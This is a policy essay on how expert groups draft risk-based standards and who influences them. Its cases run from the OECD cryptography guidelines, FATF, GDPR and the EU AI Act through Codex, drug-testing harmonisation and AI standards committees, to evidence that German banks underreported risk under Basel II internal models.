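More than 100 representatives took part in the drafting, according to the OECD (1997). They came from ministries of commerce, telecommunications and foreign affairs, police and security agencies, data protection commissions, and business. An official from the Australian Attorney-General's Department chaired the panel. Rotenberg (1997) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Marc Rotenberg* that he had served as its privacy expert.

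An OECD expert group finished the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) within its one-year mandate, and governments adopted it on 27 March 1997. The Recommendation leaves the development of encryption to the market and gives users a right to choose their method, "subject to applicable law". It says national policies "may" allow police access, but governments considering this should weigh the benefits for public safety against the risk of misuse, the cost of the infrastructure and the chance of technical failure. It takes no position on whether governments should pass a law allowing access.

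In a *New York Times* report that Young (1997) reposted to a mailing list, Marc Rotenberg, who was also EPIC's director, said that the OECD countries had "explicitly rejected" the American proposal. Baker, who had been in the US delegation, conceded in the same report that the Americans had probably raised awareness more than they had won an endorsement. Rotenberg was right that the United States had failed to get the endorsement it wanted, but the text still permits it to require key recovery at home.

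The explanation based on members' jobs would predict that a mixed group writes a mixed text, as this one did. The need for consensus explains the result equally well, because governments that disagreed could all accept a vague sentence that left the disagreement unresolved. The OECD's *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation* (2024) found no need to change the text, even though police access was still in dispute and the reviewers' background report covered it again. Reviews in 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017 had also found no need for changes.

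The effect of the guidelines is harder to judge. Jankovic (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, treats them as the start of an international relaxation of encryption rules, but adds that the lack of global regulation helped to split the market into incompatible technologies. The United States did relax its export controls over the next few years. Its software industry had been demanding that since before the OECD group met, so the guidelines may have contributed little to the change.

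### Money laundering: scaled duties with public penalties

The Financial Action Task Force combines enforcement with risk-based rules. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to stop criminals from using banks, and its delegations include finance ministries, financial supervisors and police. It requires countries to make money laundering a crime, but when it revised its 40 recommendations in February 2012, it made the risk-based approach the first of them.

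Under this recommendation, a country must first assess its money-laundering risks, and banks must assess those posed by their customers. A bank may then carry out simpler checks on a pensioner with a small savings account. It must check a foreign politician or a company with hidden owners more closely, for example by finding out where the money came from. Whatever the customer's risk, banks must report any transaction they suspect, keep records for at least five years and freeze the assets of people under UN terrorism sanctions, however small the sums.

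Officials who want to catch criminals have good reason to accept risk-based rules, because money launderers are a tiny share of customers and a bank that checks everybody equally spends most of its effort on people who have done nothing wrong. Banks liked the approach too, because it was cheaper and let them use what they knew about their customers.

The recommendation applies to the duties of banks, but the Task Force treats governments more strictly. Its assessors rate a country's laws and also how well the system works in practice, using 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. Low marks on six of the 11 have been enough to send a country to a review group. If the government doesn't fix the problems in time, the Task Force can put the country on its public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. It asks members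 to impose extra checks or countermeasures on the few countries on its "black list".

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund used data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 emerging and developing countries and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country went on the grey list. This estimate is very large and may be too high, because countries are usually listed when their institutions are weak, which also deters investors. They used a machine-learning method to choose among many control variables, but it can only adjust for weaknesses that somebody has measured.

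*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, examines payments between banks instead. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. It counts payments rather than measuring the amount of capital, so the two studies' estimates aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that a listing does harm, but how much is uncertain.

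These penalties can undermine duties scaled to risk. Supervisors may fine a bank for missing a launderer, but rarely for turning away an honest customer. Many banks have therefore closed the accounts of whole groups, such as money transfer firms and charities working in war zones, rather than assess each customer. In February 2025 the Task Force rewrote its first recommendation to press countries to allow simpler checks where risks are low. It had already permitted these checks, but banks that fear fines may still not use them.

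### Data protection: duties scale, rights do not

European data protection authorities faced a similar choice while the EU was negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They worked together in the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group created by the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Some companies and governments wanted the new law to depend much more on risk, so that harmless uses of data would carry few obligations.

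The authorities replied in May 2014 with a *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection legal frameworks*. They pointed out that the idea wasn't new, since the 1995 directive already matched security measures to risk. They accepted that companies handling riskier data should do more to show that they comply, but insisted that people's rights should not vary with the level of risk. They also worried that others were presenting the risk-based approach as a replacement for those rights.

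A hospital with patient records, for example, has to assess the impact of its data processing in advance, appoint a data protection officer and invest heavily in security. A bakery with a list of customers' phone numbers does not have to do most of this. But both must respond when customers or patients ask to see their own data.

The authorities had too few staff to inspect every business, which gave them a practical reason to accept scaled duties. But they did not want an individual's rights to depend on a company's estimate of the harm, which might be wrong or self-serving. Scaled duties and fixed rights are not fully separate, however, and the authorities conceded that basic principles such as collecting no more data than necessary are "inherently scalable", since how much data is necessary depends on the use.

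Legislators largely kept the distinction in the GDPR, adopted in 2016, and applied it to the penalties. The maximum fine for breaking most of the scaled duties is €10 million or 2% of a company's global turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice as high for violating people's rights or the basic principles. The working party, which was made up of enforcers, defended the part of the law that individuals complain to them about, but it had also helped to make much of the rest risk-based.

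### Artificial intelligence: from red lines to risk tiers

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from companies, universities and civil society. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations, neither of which would have legal force.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the drafting of the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher, had spent months on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. These included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase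 "red lines". The published guidelines discussed such uses as "critical concerns".

Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning that companies use ethical debate to delay or prevent binding law. He blamed the group's composition, by his count four ethicists and 48 others, above all from industry. This is only one participant's account, and he also considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The Commission stressed that the guidelines created no new legal obligations, so a "red line" in them would not have banned anything, although it would have made a later ban easier to demand.

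Eleven weeks after the guidelines, the same group published its policy recommendations. This time it called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. It also recommended that lawmakers sort AI systems into risk classes and respond more strongly where harm was more likely or more serious, with a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. Since the membership had barely changed, the shift suggests that the group's new mandate mattered. Public criticism of the April guidelines may also have made members bolder.

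Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists, data protection officials and representatives of consumers and industry, proposed a more detailed scheme in October 2019. It sorted algorithmic systems into a pyramid of five levels:

1. With little or no potential for harm, a system needs no special rules.
2. With some potential for harm, its operator has to meet requirements such as transparency, and authorities can check it afterwards.
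3. With regular or significant potential for harm, it may also need approval in advance.
4. With serious potential for harm, authorities may also need to monitor it continuously.
5. With an untenable potential for harm, lawmakers ban it completely or partly.

The European Commission mentioned this pyramid in its White Paper on AI of February 2020 but chose a simpler scheme with two classes. An application would normally be high-risk if both the sector and the use involved significant risks. Healthcare was a risky sector, for instance, but booking hospital appointments would usually not be a risky use. Applications that were not high-risk could join a voluntary labelling scheme. The paper contained no list of bans. A leaked draft had raised the idea of a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, but the final version proposed a public debate instead.

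The bans returned in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It prohibited a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, had to be identified as AI, and the rest faced no new duties. The Commission rejected applying the same requirements to all AI because this would burden companies whose products were unlikely to hurt anyone. It expected 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk. It estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system, which was about €170,000. It proposed banning the prohibited practices because it considered them contrary to the EU's values and fundamental rights.

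Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the expert group, argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021) that a company's assessment of risk should not decide whether people's rights apply. The data protection authorities had taken a similar position in 2014. They also wanted stronger prohibitions, and in June 2021 they called for a general ban on recognising people by their faces or other features in public places.

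They got part of what they wanted. The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibited eight practices, including social scoring by companies as well as governments, and indiscriminately collecting images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, but it still allowed police to use live facial recognition in public in limited cases. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, more than double the maximum for breaching the other duties. Legislators also added scaled duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice helps companies meet them.

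EU law had long sorted medical devices into classes of risk, so the expert group did not invent the tiers, and the German panel's scheme was more detailed than the group's. Prohibitions still entered the law despite the removal of "red lines" in 2019. Data protection authorities, members of the European Parliament and campaigners had another chance to argue for them once the Commission was writing a law rather than ethics guidelines.

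### Two separate choices

Rules can be both risk-based and enforced. A drafting group has to decide whether duties are the same for everyone or grow with the risk, and what happens to someone who breaks them. Under the money laundering standards, banks have duties that grow with the risk and still face fines, whereas an organisation that ignores the OECD's security guidelines faces no penalty under them.

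| Case | Who drafted it | Task | How duties are set | How breaches are treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Mostly criminal-law officials | Binding treaty | Same offences for everyone | Prosecution |
| OECD security guidelines, 1992 | Officials, scholars, companies | Voluntary guidelines | Scaled to likely harm | Advice to governments to provide sanctions |
| OECD security guidelines, 2002 and 2015 | Officials, companies, civil society | Voluntary guidelines | Scaled to acceptable risk | No penalties proposed |
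| OECD cryptography guidelines, 1997 | Commercial, police, security and privacy officials; business | Voluntary guidelines | Governments weigh benefits and risks of police access | Liability for misusing keys |
| Financial Action Task Force, 2012 | Finance ministries, supervisors, police | Standards for national law | Mostly scaled, some fixed | Sanctions for banks; public lists for countries |
| Data protection, 2014–2016 | Data protection authorities advised; EU legislators decided | Advice, then law | Duties partly scaled, rights fixed | Orders and fines |
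| EU AI Act, 2018–2024 | Mixed expert group advised; Commission and legislators decided | Voluntary guidelines, then law | Bans, then duties by tier | Fines, highest for banned practices |

A group's mandate explains the right-hand column fairly well. Groups that drafted binding texts, or standards for national law, attached consequences to breaches, while those writing voluntary guidelines mostly left consequences to others. This is partly true by definition, since voluntary guidelines can't impose penalties. The mandate explains less about how groups set duties. The OECD's security experts and the Task Force had very different tasks, yet both chose to scale duties to risk.

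Members' jobs are a weaker guide to which approach a group will favour. Criminal-law officials wrote a criminal treaty, but a group that included police and supervisors supported risk-based duties for banks, and a group with many companies in it recommended criminal sanctions in 1992. Practical limits seem to matter at least as much as members' jobs. When a rule covers millions of customers, computers or data files, no authority can inspect them all, so officials of almost any background have a reason to concentrate on the worst risks.

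These seven cases are enough to reject the claim that enforcers always write enforcement rules, but not to estimate how often they do. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, and they influenced one another, as when the OECD cited the Council of Europe or data protection authorities joined the debate over AI. The organisation that writes the mandate also usually chooses the kind of member, so explanations based on mandate and on membership tend to predict the same result.

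A better test would be to give similar people a different task. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention has done something like this by setting up a working group on AI, made up of members of the committee's bureau and up to eight other members or experts. The group's terms of reference from the Council of Europe bar it from drafting or negotiating a new instrument. If its cybercrime specialists still recommend new offences, that would be some evidence that their profession influences their recommendations more than their instructions do.

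## Who sits on these groups, and does it change the standard?

It helps to ask separately who attends an expert group, who influences the discussion, and whether the text changes as a result. Critics often count the company representatives and conclude that companies wrote the rules, while defenders point to the charities and trade unions that also attended. Attendance alone doesn't show who shaped the rules, because a company may send ten people who mostly listen while one trade union lawyer rewrites a clause. Even someone who seems to win every argument may be asking only for what everyone else already wanted.

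Attendance lists show who was present. Researchers need voting records, the names of drafters or interviews to work out who had influence. To show that someone changed the text, they need successive drafts and a good guess at what the group would otherwise have written, so such evidence is rare.

The underlying worry is what political scientists call capture. Redert's (2021) study of the EU's financial agencies, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, warns that officials who depend on a few companies for expertise may end up with policies that systematically favour those companies over the public. A more varied membership should reduce the risk, but Redert found that members of the agencies' advisory councils had unequal resources.

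### Food: safe residues, divided governments

The 189 members of Codex, 188 countries and the EU, adopt food standards by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. Observers may speak but not vote. Of the 225 formal observers, 140 represented industry and 13 represented public interests, according to *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling*.

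Company employees also attend as members of government delegations. *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* counts them together with industry observers at two committee meetings in 2019. The two groups made up a third of participants at the labelling committee and more than 40% at the nutrition committee, where they nearly matched the number of officials from governments, UN agencies and the Codex secretariat combined. A seat in a delegation is worth more than an observer's because anyone in the delegation who stands in for the country's representative may be able to cast its vote, as *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* points out. Many governments sent no one. An average of 68 members sent delegations to the nutrition committee each year between 2015 and 2019. High-income countries made up about 45% of the attendance and low-income countries 7%.

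Codex's closest votes concerned drugs that make farm animals grow faster. Independent scientists convened by two UN agencies first estimate how much of each drug a person could eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. They then propose limits on residues in meat that would keep people below that amount.

In 1995 the limits for five growth hormones reached Step 8, the last stage of Codex's procedure. Spain, speaking for the EU's members, proposed waiting for a conference on the subject later that year, but the proposal lost by 31 votes to 28. Governments then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session. The United States had asked for a secret ballot, and the European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's commitment to transparency.

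The vote on ractopamine, which makes pigs and cattle leaner and more muscular, was even closer. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records three ballots. Delegates agreed by 92 votes to 41 to vote in secret, this time at the EU's request, and by 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits at all. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, so the result would have been a tie if one supporter had voted the other way. UN News (2012) reported seven abstentions.

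The scientists found the residues safe for people who ate the meat, but this did not settle either vote because governments were also deciding whether they might have to accept a farming practice that they or their voters disliked. The EU has banned growth promoters and imports of meat from treated animals since 1996, according to *Ractopamine* (2012), an EU Council note. In the American account, opposition to the ractopamine limits came mainly from consumer concerns. Opponents of the limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, cited animal welfare and possible antimicrobial resistance, and the Americans replied that these issues were outside Codex's mandate. Governments had held up the rBST limits since 1995. They failed to agree again in 2015, even after a third safety assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

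Codex had tried to settle how much such concerns should count. At the 1995 session it adopted four statements of principle that gave science the leading role but left some room for other factors. Under the fourth, a country that agreed about health protection but objected on other grounds could decline to accept a standard without blocking it. The EU's members tried to have that statement deleted and failed. Declining would have protected them little, because under the WTO's new sanitary agreement an exporting country could rely on a Codex standard in a trade dispute whether or not the importer had accepted it.

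Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* called the 2012 result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests. The United States and Canada had already won a WTO challenge to the EU's hormone ban in 1998, but the EU kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs on its exports.

The science on ractopamine was also less settled than the American delegates suggested. The safe daily intake was based on a study of six healthy men, which the European Food Safety Authority had criticised in 2009 as too small.

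Countries that exported treated meat led one side of these votes, and countries that banned the drugs led the other. Positions also varied with the drug. China, for example, voted with the United States against postponing the hormone decision in 1995 but opposed the ractopamine limits in 2012. Counting lobbyists would not have predicted these results. The votes decided only whether the proposed limits would become a standard, so they show little about who can change a draft.

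Codex's guidelines on front-of-package nutrition labels are a better test of that. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* concludes that arguments from high-income countries, corporations and ministries other than health had a disproportionate influence on them. But these arguments may have won partly because they suited Codex's mandate, which includes fair trade in food. Codex has also traditionally treated risk as the danger unsafe food poses to an individual rather than the harm unhealthy diets do to a population.

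### Medicines: companies help write the tests

Drug companies have had formal seats since 1990 in what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. The European Community, Japan and the United States each supplied a regulator and an industry association, so companies held three of the six founding seats. The founders wanted to stop companies having to repeat tests for each market. A guideline goes through five steps:

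1. Regulators and company scientists in an expert working group agree on a technical document.
2. The council's members endorse the document, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
3. Regulators publish the draft at home and collect comments, and the experts revise it.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

Only regulators adopt the final text, but by then company scientists have helped to write it.

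In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed found that harmonisation had lowered several requirements for testing whether drugs are toxic. For example, American regulators had wanted companies to test drugs intended for long-term use for 12 months in dogs or other non-rodents, but a 1998 guideline made nine months the norm. Companies had also run cancer studies lasting about two years in both rats and mice. From 1997 they could replace one of these studies with a shorter test, for instance in genetically modified mice.

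Abraham and Reed argued that the science did not support the council's claim that such changes kept patients just as safe. They thought regulators and companies had used talk of innovation and progress to justify weaker tests, possibly harming public health.

Regulators replied that common rules spare animals, and patients in clinical trials, from tests that add nothing. This is clearly true of some changes. In 1991 the participants agreed to drop the classic LD50 test, in which researchers find the dose that kills half of a group of animals. Replacing a two-year mouse study also saves animals. The argument is weaker for the dog studies, because a nine-month study needs about as many dogs as a 12-month one. Regulators instead justified that change by reviewing drugs for which six-month and 12-month studies gave different results, and judging that nine months would usually be enough.

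Whether the standard was "lowered" also depends on the starting point. European regulators already accepted six months and continued to, so the change mattered mainly in the United States.

In medicines, then, companies took part in the groups and influenced the discussions, and the text changed in ways that saved them money. It is harder to say that they caused the change, since regulators also wanted faster approvals and fewer animal tests. No one has shown that the shorter tests harmed patients, but such harm would be hard to detect because nobody knows what the longer studies would have found.

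Regulators later tested one such reduction before making it. From 2013 they asked companies to predict whether two-year rat studies would add useful information about a drug's cancer risk, and compared the predictions with the results when the studies ended. In 2022 they adopted a guideline that lets companies skip the rat study for some drugs. Comparing predictions with results provides much better evidence than agreement among experts, whoever employs them.

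The council reorganised itself in October 2015 as an association under Swiss law and opened its assembly to more regulators. Regulators from Brazil, China and South Korea joined within two years, as did associations representing makers of generic and biotechnology drugs. Patient groups have no membership category, so the reform mostly added members of the kinds the council already had.

### Why some countries have more influence

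Companies from some countries also do better than those from others. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli attribute this to how well a country's standards system fits the international one.

ISO and IEC accept one member body per country, so a company normally has to win support at home first. In Germany, one national body tells companies about new international projects early and gathers their views into a single position. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards and often compete, so companies tend to hear later and find it harder to agree. When Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies on both sides of the Atlantic, European companies reported getting information earlier and having more success influencing international product standards.

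In accounting, where the United States has one dominant standard-setter and continental Europe had a patchwork, American companies did better. The size of the American market is unlikely to explain both results, since the market was equally large in both cases. However, the survey relied on companies' own reports of their influence, so some may have felt successful because they wanted little, and others may have blamed the system because they lost.

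### Artificial intelligence: who writes the EU's standards?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. The best public count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The organisation searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added some people whom other online sources identified as members. It found 143 people, 55% of whom worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

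Some countries publish the membership of the national committees that decide how to vote on JTC 21's drafts. They show a similar pattern:

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
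| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 members is incomplete. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the search probably missed over a quarter of them. It also likely over-represented consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, because they, unlike civil servants, gain from advertising their membership on LinkedIn, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias.

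The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire whose results are on a closed platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how the organisers classified them.

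Both counts could be right. If the questionnaire treated consultants as independent experts, the 24 consultants and the 36 people from universities, think tanks and civil society would make up 60 of the 143. Another 29 people are in none of the categories that Corporate Europe Observatory reported. If 12 of them were public officials, the total would be 72, just over half. The dispute may therefore be largely about whose interests consultants represent, and consultants do not have to name their clients.

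Büthe and Mattli's argument depends on a company working mainly through the national body in its own country, but a multinational can join the national body wherever it has an office. One participant described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position that their national committee has agreed, but they can help to shape it.

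Only a few members do much of the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed it and at most five wrote the standards. This favours companies that can pay someone to do it full-time, but it also lets a few persistent outsiders have some effect. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European trade union federation leads a task group on widening participation. Both receive EU funding but have no vote. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by the human rights organisation WITNESS, says that civil society is barely present. Yet WITNESS has itself proposed definitions and ways of evaluating watermarks since joining through the British standards body in March 2026.

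Commission officials may be among the most influential people in the working groups. The seven who attend have no vote, but the Commission decides whether a standard gets legal effect, so experts have good reason to listen when an official says a draft falls short of the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, call the Commission's part in the working groups exceptional, especially on fundamental rights, and warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards.

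In a dispute over quality management, these officials and other experts prevailed over large companies. American technology companies pushed the committee to adopt the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European one. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own opportunity and profit. After a dispute that lasted more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also rejected the international standard, and the result was EN 18286.

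Despite their numbers, the companies did not get the text they wanted, at least on this point. The account of their lobbying comes from anonymous interviews, but the Commission confirmed the mismatch between the definitions. The companies most likely failed because the Commission has the power to withhold legal effect.

Companies' earlier work can have more influence on other drafts. In autumn 2024 more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six worked for companies. A committee that starts from someone else's draft may overlook an unsuitable definition. The expert who had sat on both committees said nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition of risk until the Europeans had to apply it to a law.

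The Commission argues that companies have much of the necessary knowledge and also have to use the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because these would exclude AI providers. The Commission's argument is a good reason to include engineers from AI companies, who know how a system fails and which tests are practical. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much bias is acceptable in a system that screens job applicants, since that is not a technical question and the applicants bear the harm.

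Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose that the Commission, rather than the committees, preside over the rules for politically disputed digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission's own October 2026 proposal would instead widen the committees by strengthening the duty of standards bodies to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, The Brussels Times reported.

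### How weaker parties gained ground

Dominant groups do not always stay dominant. *Regime complexity and expertise in transnational governance* (Quack, 2013) examines accounting and copyright because change seemed least likely in those fields. Small groups of powerful actors had controlled the rules in both for more than three decades.

In accounting, public officials gained influence once private standards became binding. In 2005 the EU required listed companies to use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body. This gave officials who had left the details to accountants a stronger claim to supervise them, and in 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities began to oversee the organisation.

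The officials also changed the text of the standard. In October 2008, European governments pressured the accounting board into letting banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses at market prices. The board skipped its usual public consultation to do so. European banks benefited most, so greater public control did not necessarily favour the public over industry.

Copyright campaigners faced an alliance of governments and large rights holders in treaty negotiations. Quack describes how they turned to private rule-making instead, helped by sympathetic experts and a message that matched what many people were already doing online. The best-known example is Creative Commons, which in 2002 published standard licences that authors could use to let others copy their work. The licences work within existing copyright law and did not change the treaties, but any author could use them without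 government consent.

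## What happens when a standard lets firms measure their own risk?

A company without a seat on the committee can still influence how a standard works if the standard lets it measure its own risk. Many risk-based rules allow this, because companies usually know more about their own risks than officials do. The best evidence on the results comes from banking. Under a 2004 Basel Committee agreement, large banks can estimate the riskiness of their own loans, and enough borrowers default every year for researchers to check the estimates.

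### From fixed weights to banks' own models

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is capital, roughly the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators set a minimum level of capital because banks tend to hold too little. Shareholders keep the profits from risky lending, while deposit insurance and bailouts cover part of the losses.

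The Committee's first agreement, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. It sorted loans and other assets into classes and counted each at 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100% of its value. Loans to companies counted in full, so a bank that lent 100 million to a company needed 8 million of capital, whether the borrower was a steady water utility or an airline close to bankruptcy.

Supervisors could check this sum easily, but critics said the rule encouraged banks to choose the riskier borrowers in each class, as *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) recounts. The airline pays a higher interest rate than the utility, and the bank needs no more capital to lend to it.

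The second agreement, Basel II, gave banks a choice. Under the standard approach, they kept fixed weights, still 100% for companies without an external credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based approach, they used their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in an advanced version, how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

The Committee kept control of the formula that turns these estimates into capital requirements, and national supervisors had to approve each model. German banks, for example, had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years. The Committee set the formula so that banks using their own models would need slightly less capital on average than under the standard approach, to compensate them for the cost of meeting these requirements.

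### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Banks lose money on some loans every year and can cover the average loss from interest and money they have set aside, but they need capital for unusually bad years. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the formula sets capital at a level that losses should exceed only once in a thousand years on average. The Committee chose such a strict level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

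For a loan to a large company, the formula is:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × A

- K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan.
- PD, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower will default within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after selling any collateral.
- R is a correlation that reflects how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the wider economy. The Committee set it at 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it is higher for safer companies.
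- N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse.
- A adjusts for the length of the loan, M, in years. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The term beginning with N is the probability of default in a once-in-a-thousand-years slump. Multiplying it by LGD gives the loss in such a year. The formula then subtracts the average loss, PD × LGD, which the bank should already have covered.

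Suppose a bank lends 100 million for 2.5 years to a large company and would lose 45% of the loan if the company defaulted. The bank's staff could defend a default probability of either 1% or 0.5%.

| Step (amounts in millions) | Bank reports 1% | Bank reports 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Probability of default in a severe slump | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in a severe slump | 6.31 | 4.40 |
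| Average loss, subtracted | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Adjustment for length, A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement | 7.39 | 5.57 |

Reporting the lower figure cuts the bank's requirement by about 1.8 million, or a quarter, enough to support another loan of about 33 million to a similar company. Nobody can tell from this one loan which figure was right, since the company will most likely repay it either way.

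The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers. Halving a default probability of 2% cuts the requirement by 20%, while halving one of 0.1% cuts it by 34%.

### Did banks underreport their risks?

Behn and colleagues compared estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not. German supervisors approved models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had loans with and without an approved model. It reported default probabilities for both, but only those from approved models counted towards its capital requirement. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two such banks, with one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

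The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and ran until 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the models, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans.

For the same company in the same year, banks reported a default probability 22–29% lower when the figure counted towards their capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced that requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Yet losses on these loans were similar to or higher than losses on the others.

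The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. An earlier draft of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), put actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above predicted rates. That gap is large compared with the median borrower's reported default probability of 0.38%. By the researchers' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

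The recession during this period could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap appeared in every year, including during the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans still under the standard approach did not show the same bias.

The researchers also worked out interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and found that banks charged as much or more for the loans they had reported as safer. The banks therefore seem to have known about the risk. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that banks might also have charged more where they faced less competition, but that wouldn't explain why banks underreported risk most where they had most to gain, which was for low-risk borrowers and at banks short of capital. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse under the advanced version, which left more to the bank's judgement. The bias was smaller for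 the few companies with an external credit rating, which gave supervisors something to compare with the bank's figure.

Banks can underestimate risk without committing fraud. The underestimation was concentrated in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. They did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when those borrowers' loans moved to the new approach.

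Behn and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, a loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its main customer has less reason to record the news if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement.

Misreporting was hard to spot, even though supervisors had approved the models and banks had to validate them every year, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected data on revisions to banks' risk models and concluded that the penalties in use also failed to deter misreporting.

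The study covers only Germany over a few years, and it does not weigh the reform's harms against its benefits. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have helped borrowers. The reform also moved business towards the large banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

### What happened when banks rated the same borrowers?

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes another test, in which supervisors gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its estimates for a hypothetical loan to each listed borrower to which it had real exposure. Because the borrowers were the same and most of the loans had the same terms, differences in the estimates came mainly from the methods of the banks and their supervisors.

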